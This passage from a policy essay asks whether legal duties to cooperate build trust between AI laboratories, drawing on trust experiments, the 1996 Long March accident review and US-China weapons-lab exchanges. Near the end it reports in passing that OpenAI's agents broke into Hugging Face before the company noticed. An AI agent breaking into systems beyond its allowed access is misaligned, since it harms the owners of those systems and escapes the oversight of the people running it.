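A regulator could try the same approach when it lifts a duty on AI companies, but the effect would probably be weaker. The players were anonymous and learned nothing about each other's contributions until the end, so they had little besides the message to base their decisions on. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic would also have their years of experience with each other.

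### What minimum requirements do to effort

In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a milder form of control. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double. The principal could either impose a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 12 on average if the principal imposed it and about 25 if not. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 17.5 and 23. A minimum of 20 made little difference overall, because it forced the least generous agents to give more.

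Falk and Kosfeld's explanation was that agents felt mistrusted. If people at AI companies react in the same way, a laboratory that made its partner promise to report every serious flaw might hear only about those flaws, because the partner's engineers would stop mentioning odd results that turn out to matter later.

Later researchers qualified this finding. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, part of a register of replications, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012, with a mixed outcome. They repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but usually found them too small to cancel out the benefits of the minimum. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found that a minimum often did no harm when both players had agreed on it. In another experiment, the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

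A law that applied equally to every AI laboratory would be closer to a minimum that binds both players, so Anthropic's engineers would have little reason to see it as an insult from OpenAI. Falk and Kosfeld's result is more relevant when one laboratory imposes terms on another, especially if the one imposing them is larger.

### Contracts that support trust

Evidence from companies is more favourable to contracts. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?*, surveyed senior managers about how their companies bought information services. Managers whose contracts were more customised also relied more on norms and trust between the partners (relational governance), and using both was associated with better results.

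Zenger argues in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* that a contract reduces how much trust a company needs at the start. If the contract covers the most obvious ways of cheating, the company can risk trusting its partner on matters that are hard to write down. Zenger adds that managers with an established partner do not talk about the contract's importance because it no longer matters by then, although it may have been vital at the beginning.

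The survey cannot show that the contracts produced the trust, since companies may find it easier to negotiate a detailed contract with a partner they already trust. But across 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations, more use of contracts also tended to go with more trust.

Some experiments, which can separate cause from effect, also support Poppo and Zenger. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) varied how much people trusted each other and how well they could enforce a deal. Better enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade when trust was high, and more trust did little good when enforcement was poor. This is discouraging for laboratories that hope a contract will make up for a complete lack of trust.

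Penalties may be more useful between groups than within them. *Sanctioning and trustworthiness across ethnic groups* (Bartoš and Levely, 2018) reports a trust game in Afghanistan in which the possibility of a sanction made people more trustworthy towards members of other ethnic groups but not towards their own. *Why Trust Out-Groups?* reports another trust game, with one group whose members had to share and exchange things and another whose members did not. Those who did not have to share trusted outsiders more when they could punish them, while the option to punish made no difference to those who did. Rival companies are more like separate groups than like members of one group, so these results suggest that penalties could help them.

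These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use the word "trust" for different things. Robbins (2016) argues that constraints on people's behaviour increase trust in them as long as everyone credits the good behaviour to the situation. This kind of trust is close to what the Yamagishis call assurance, and it lasts only as long as the constraint does. Malhotra and Murnighan measured how much trust remained after the constraint was removed, whereas most of the managers in Poppo and Zenger's study still had their contracts.

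The wording of a contract may also matter. Weber and Bauman, in *The cognitive and behavioral impact of promotion and prevention contracts on trust*, found that people judged a partner more benevolent when the contract described what the parties hoped to achieve than when it described what they must prevent. Malhotra and Murnighan suggest non-binding agreements, which set expectations but leave each side free to break them. The informal tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 were closer to such an agreement than was the binding one they later failed to complete.

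If OpenAI and Anthropic sign a contract, the best evidence of trust will come from how they handle matters it doesn't cover. Suppose it requires each company to report dangerous flaws within a week but does not mention minor ones. A company that reports minor flaws anyway gives its partner some reason to think well of it.

### The Long March accident review

The US government penalised two companies for helping to investigate a 1996 rocket accident in China, although the investigation seems to have gone well. The fullest public account is the 1999 report of a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox, which strongly criticised the companies.

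On 15 February 1996, China's new Long March 3B rocket veered off course seconds into its first flight, from the Xichang launch centre, and crashed into a hillside. The crash killed six people by the official count and destroyed Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. It was the third American-built satellite lost in a Long March launch in 38 months.

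China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, announced on 27 February that a broken wire in the guidance unit had caused the crash. In March the insurers insisted on an independent review of that conclusion. Great Wall could have refused, but few companies will launch a satellite without insurance, so it would have struggled to find customers. In April it asked Wah Lim, a senior vice-president at Loral, to chair the review. Lim recruited colleagues from Loral, two engineers from its competitor Hughes, and several European and retired experts. Nobody forced Loral or Hughes to take part, but both wanted to keep launching satellites from China.

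The reviewers met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and then in Beijing. They doubted the Chinese explanation because it did not account for all the data the rocket had transmitted before it crashed. In their preliminary report, they pointed out two other possible locations for the fault and recommended tests to decide between the three possibilities. The Chinese engineers ran the tests, ruled out their original explanation, and traced the fault to a power amplifier in a different part of the guidance unit.

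In May, Loral sent the preliminary report to Great Wall before any American official had reviewed it. Satellite launch rockets have much in common with missiles, so American law treats technical help with a foreign rocket as a defence service that requires a State Department licence. Neither company had obtained one for the review.

The companies defended themselves in reports to the State Department. Loral argued that its staff had acted in good faith and that any harm to American interests was minimal. It later said that it had not advised the Chinese on how to fix the rocket, and that sending the report without official review had broken its own policy. Hughes denied that its employees had made any unauthorised export.

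Loral's defence that it had not fixed the rocket was weak, because the Chinese engineers had blamed the wrong part and mainly needed to know where else to look, which the reviewers told them. A Defense Department assessment concluded that both companies had committed a serious violation. Officials from several agencies who reviewed the case again in 1998 were more measured. They thought the original review might have helped the Chinese find the fault sooner, but were most concerned that it had exposed them to Western methods of diagnosing failures, which could make all their rockets and missiles more reliable.

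Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, made up of a $14 million penalty and $6 million to be spent on complying with export rules. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in March 2003. Their settlement covered 123 alleged violations, some connected with an earlier Long March crash in 1995, and they expressed regret for not obtaining licences. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the companies.

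The review may well have increased the engineers' confidence in each other, although nobody measured it. The next Long March 3B flew successfully in August 1997 carrying another Loral satellite, but that mainly shows that the customer and its insurers had regained confidence in the rocket.

AI laboratories could face the same problem when they test a foreign competitor's model. Suppose an American laboratory took part in the tests Musk has proposed and found that a Chinese model helped with a biological weapon in 12 out of 100 attempts. Reporting that number would reveal little about the American laboratory's methods. But if the laboratory also explained how it had traced the failure to one stage of training, the Chinese company might use the same diagnostic method to build a more capable model. Although the explanation would make the report much more useful for safety, the laboratory would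 find it much harder to defend to a congressional committee.

### The Cox Committee and its critics

By 1998 the Long March case had become a political scandal. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was a major donor to the Democratic Party, and in February President Clinton had approved the launch of another Loral satellite in China while prosecutors were still investigating the company. In June the House of Representatives set up a committee of five Republicans and four Democrats under Cox. All nine approved its report, and a public version came out in May 1999.

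The committee found that Loral and Hughes knew they needed a licence and went ahead without one. It also found that they had made Chinese rockets more reliable and passed on information that could help with future missiles. Its most alarming claim, which did not concern the two companies, was that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads.

Four scholars associated with Stanford University, among them the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, published a critical assessment of the Cox Committee's report in December 1999. They found factual errors and inflammatory language in the report, and thought several of its conclusions went beyond the evidence. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied with a list of fifty errors in the critics' essays.

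American intelligence agencies also assessed the damage in 1999. They agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and thought this had probably helped its programme. But China had also learned from published work, conferences, contact with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. This makes it hard to judge whether an exchange leaked too much. For example, knowing whether Chinese missiles became more reliable after 1996 would not be enough to establish whether the Loral review had helped improve them.

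The violation of licensing rules is much better established than the harm to national security. Loral's engineers sent the report without the permission they needed. They might have avoided most of the trouble by showing the report to officials first.

Congress tightened the export rules before the committee reported. An October 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control back to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. It also required American companies to get a licence before helping investigate a failed foreign launch, and required the Defense Department to monitor foreign launches of American satellites.

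These rules applied to the whole American satellite industry, including companies that had never worked with China. Manufacturers complained that they were losing customers to European competitors, some of which advertised satellites with no American parts. The rules were probably only one cause of the lost business, since demand for satellites also slumped after 2000. A law of January 2013 allowed most commercial satellites to return to Commerce Department control but kept the restrictions on China.

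### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In the mid-1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and with civilian institutes. The program was a smaller version of the work Los Alamos was doing in Russia. The laboratories chose comparatively safe subjects, such as guarding nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying a test ban. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material.

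The programme ended within about a year, amid accusations of espionage. In March 1999, as newspapers reported that China had stolen a warhead design, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist. The Cox report, published two months later, described scientific exchanges as one of the ways China collected secrets. Congress then restricted visits to the weapons laboratories by citizens of China and other countries it considered sensitive.

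The accusations were probably not the only reason the exchanges stopped. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but China suspended several dialogues with Washington in response. The two governments later resumed joint work on nuclear security, mostly through civilian agencies, and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

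Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. The trips to China that drew investigators' attention took place in the 1980s, before the exchange programme began. Still, a Los Alamos scientist thinking of volunteering for the programme could reasonably have decided against it.

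The comparison with Russia is useful because the same American laboratories used much the same methods in both countries. Cooperation with Russia lasted a little over 20 years from the laboratory directors' first visits in 1992, while the exchanges with China lasted about four. Political support explains much of the difference. The US government badly wanted Russian nuclear material kept safe after the Soviet collapse, whereas it faced no comparable emergency in China.

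Participants in such exchanges can partly protect themselves by keeping records. If two AI laboratories wrote down what each side disclosed at every meeting and who had approved it, an engineer later accused of wrongdoing could point to the record. This would not satisfy critics who thought the whole project a mistake, but they would find it harder to blame the engineer for someone else's leak.

### Four ways that cooperation backfires

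| What goes wrong | Example | Whether voluntary projects share the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance reveals nothing about motives | Partners bound by a contract in Malhotra and Murnighan's game | Partly, if contracts, publicity or self-interest would make anyone comply |
| The joint task fails | Former competitors in Worchel's 1977 experiment | Yes |
| The exchange leaks something valuable | Methods of diagnosing failures in the Long March review | Yes |
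| Outsiders punish those who took part | Penalties for Loral and Hughes | Yes, and a volunteer has no legal duty to point to |

The only problem that compulsion directly causes is that a laboratory's participation reveals little about its motives, and even voluntary projects may have this problem. A laboratory that joins a project because its customers expect it to chooses freely, but its rivals learn little from that choice. People can also learn about each other during contact they did not choose, provided the rules leave them some freedom in how to behave.

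The effect on trust differs in each case. Compliance under a strict contract leaves trust roughly where it was. A failed project or a leak can reduce it, particularly if one side suspects the other did it on purpose. Punishment by outsiders need not reduce trust between the participants. If regulators fined Anthropic and Google for sharing too much with each other, the two companies might think no worse of each other, but their lawyers would probably stop them from doing it again.

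A project can also backfire because it succeeds. If the Long March reviewers had accepted the broken wire as the cause, they would have given China less useful information, and officials would have had less reason to object. Before a joint project begins, laboratories should ask what a successful result would teach the other side and whether their own government would object.

### What a legal duty could achieve without trust

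A law could make laboratories share safety findings even if they did not trust each other. In the earlier example, a laboratory gains at most 2 by withholding a finding instead of sharing it, whether it is well-meaning or exploitative. An expected penalty of more than 2 would therefore make either kind share, whatever it believed about its rival.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be worth more than 4, and if they caught one in ten, more than 20. Regulators could fairly easily notice that a laboratory had skipped a scheduled test of a rival's model, but they would have much more trouble noticing that it had kept quiet about an incident known only to its own staff. Embedded evaluators and legal protection for employees who report violations could raise the chance of detection.

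Even perfect enforcement would not help if a laboratory failed to recognise an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a week before an alert made the company investigate, so a duty to report within a day of discovery would have changed little. A law would also have to require the monitoring needed to discover incidents.

A 2025 California law required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports did not go to competitors, and the law exempted them from public records requests. Confidentiality makes a company more willing to describe what went wrong, but another laboratory with the same weakness may not hear about it. A regulator could solve most of this problem by removing commercial details and sending a short technical warning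 to every developer within a few days.

A duty to test each other's models would be harder to enforce well. The law could assign testers by lot, so that no laboratory could choose a lenient tester or target a rival. It could also fix the number of hours testers must spend, but it could not make them curious. A reluctant laboratory might send junior staff to run standard tests and report that it had found nothing. To detect this, the regulator could occasionally give testers a model in which it had planted a hidden flaw. A laboratory that repeatedly missed such flaws would have to explain why.

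A legal duty to share warnings could also protect laboratories from some outsiders, because a laboratory that shares a warning under a statute is much less exposed to the charge that it conspired with competitors. American air accident investigations are a useful model. The National Transportation Safety Board can invite the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer to contribute engineers, but it runs the investigation and writes the final report itself. Plaintiffs cannot use that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Loral's engineers had no equivalent body above them to decide what they could send to Beijing.

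Laboratories would learn little about each other from obeying the law, as with the compelled task in the earlier example. If Congress repealed it after years of perfect compliance, laboratories that were too suspicious to share voluntarily before it passed would probably still be too suspicious.

Conduct beyond the legal minimum would be more informative than compliance alone. Suppose the law allows 15 days to report an incident, and one laboratory calls an affected competitor within an hour. If 60% of trustworthy laboratories and 20% of exploitative ones would make that call, it would raise the competitor's confidence that the laboratory is trustworthy from 50% to 75%. This is a reason to set the legal minimum high enough to prevent serious harm without regulating every detail of how laboratories communicate.

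A regulator could use the law to measure trust. After several years of compulsory sharing, it could choose some pairs of laboratories at random and, for one year, stop requiring them to share one low-risk category of warnings with each other. If they went on sharing as much as the other pairs, the regulator would have reason to extend the experiment to a more sensitive category. If they stopped, it would know that they had been sharing mainly because the law required it, and could restore the requirement before anything important went unreported.
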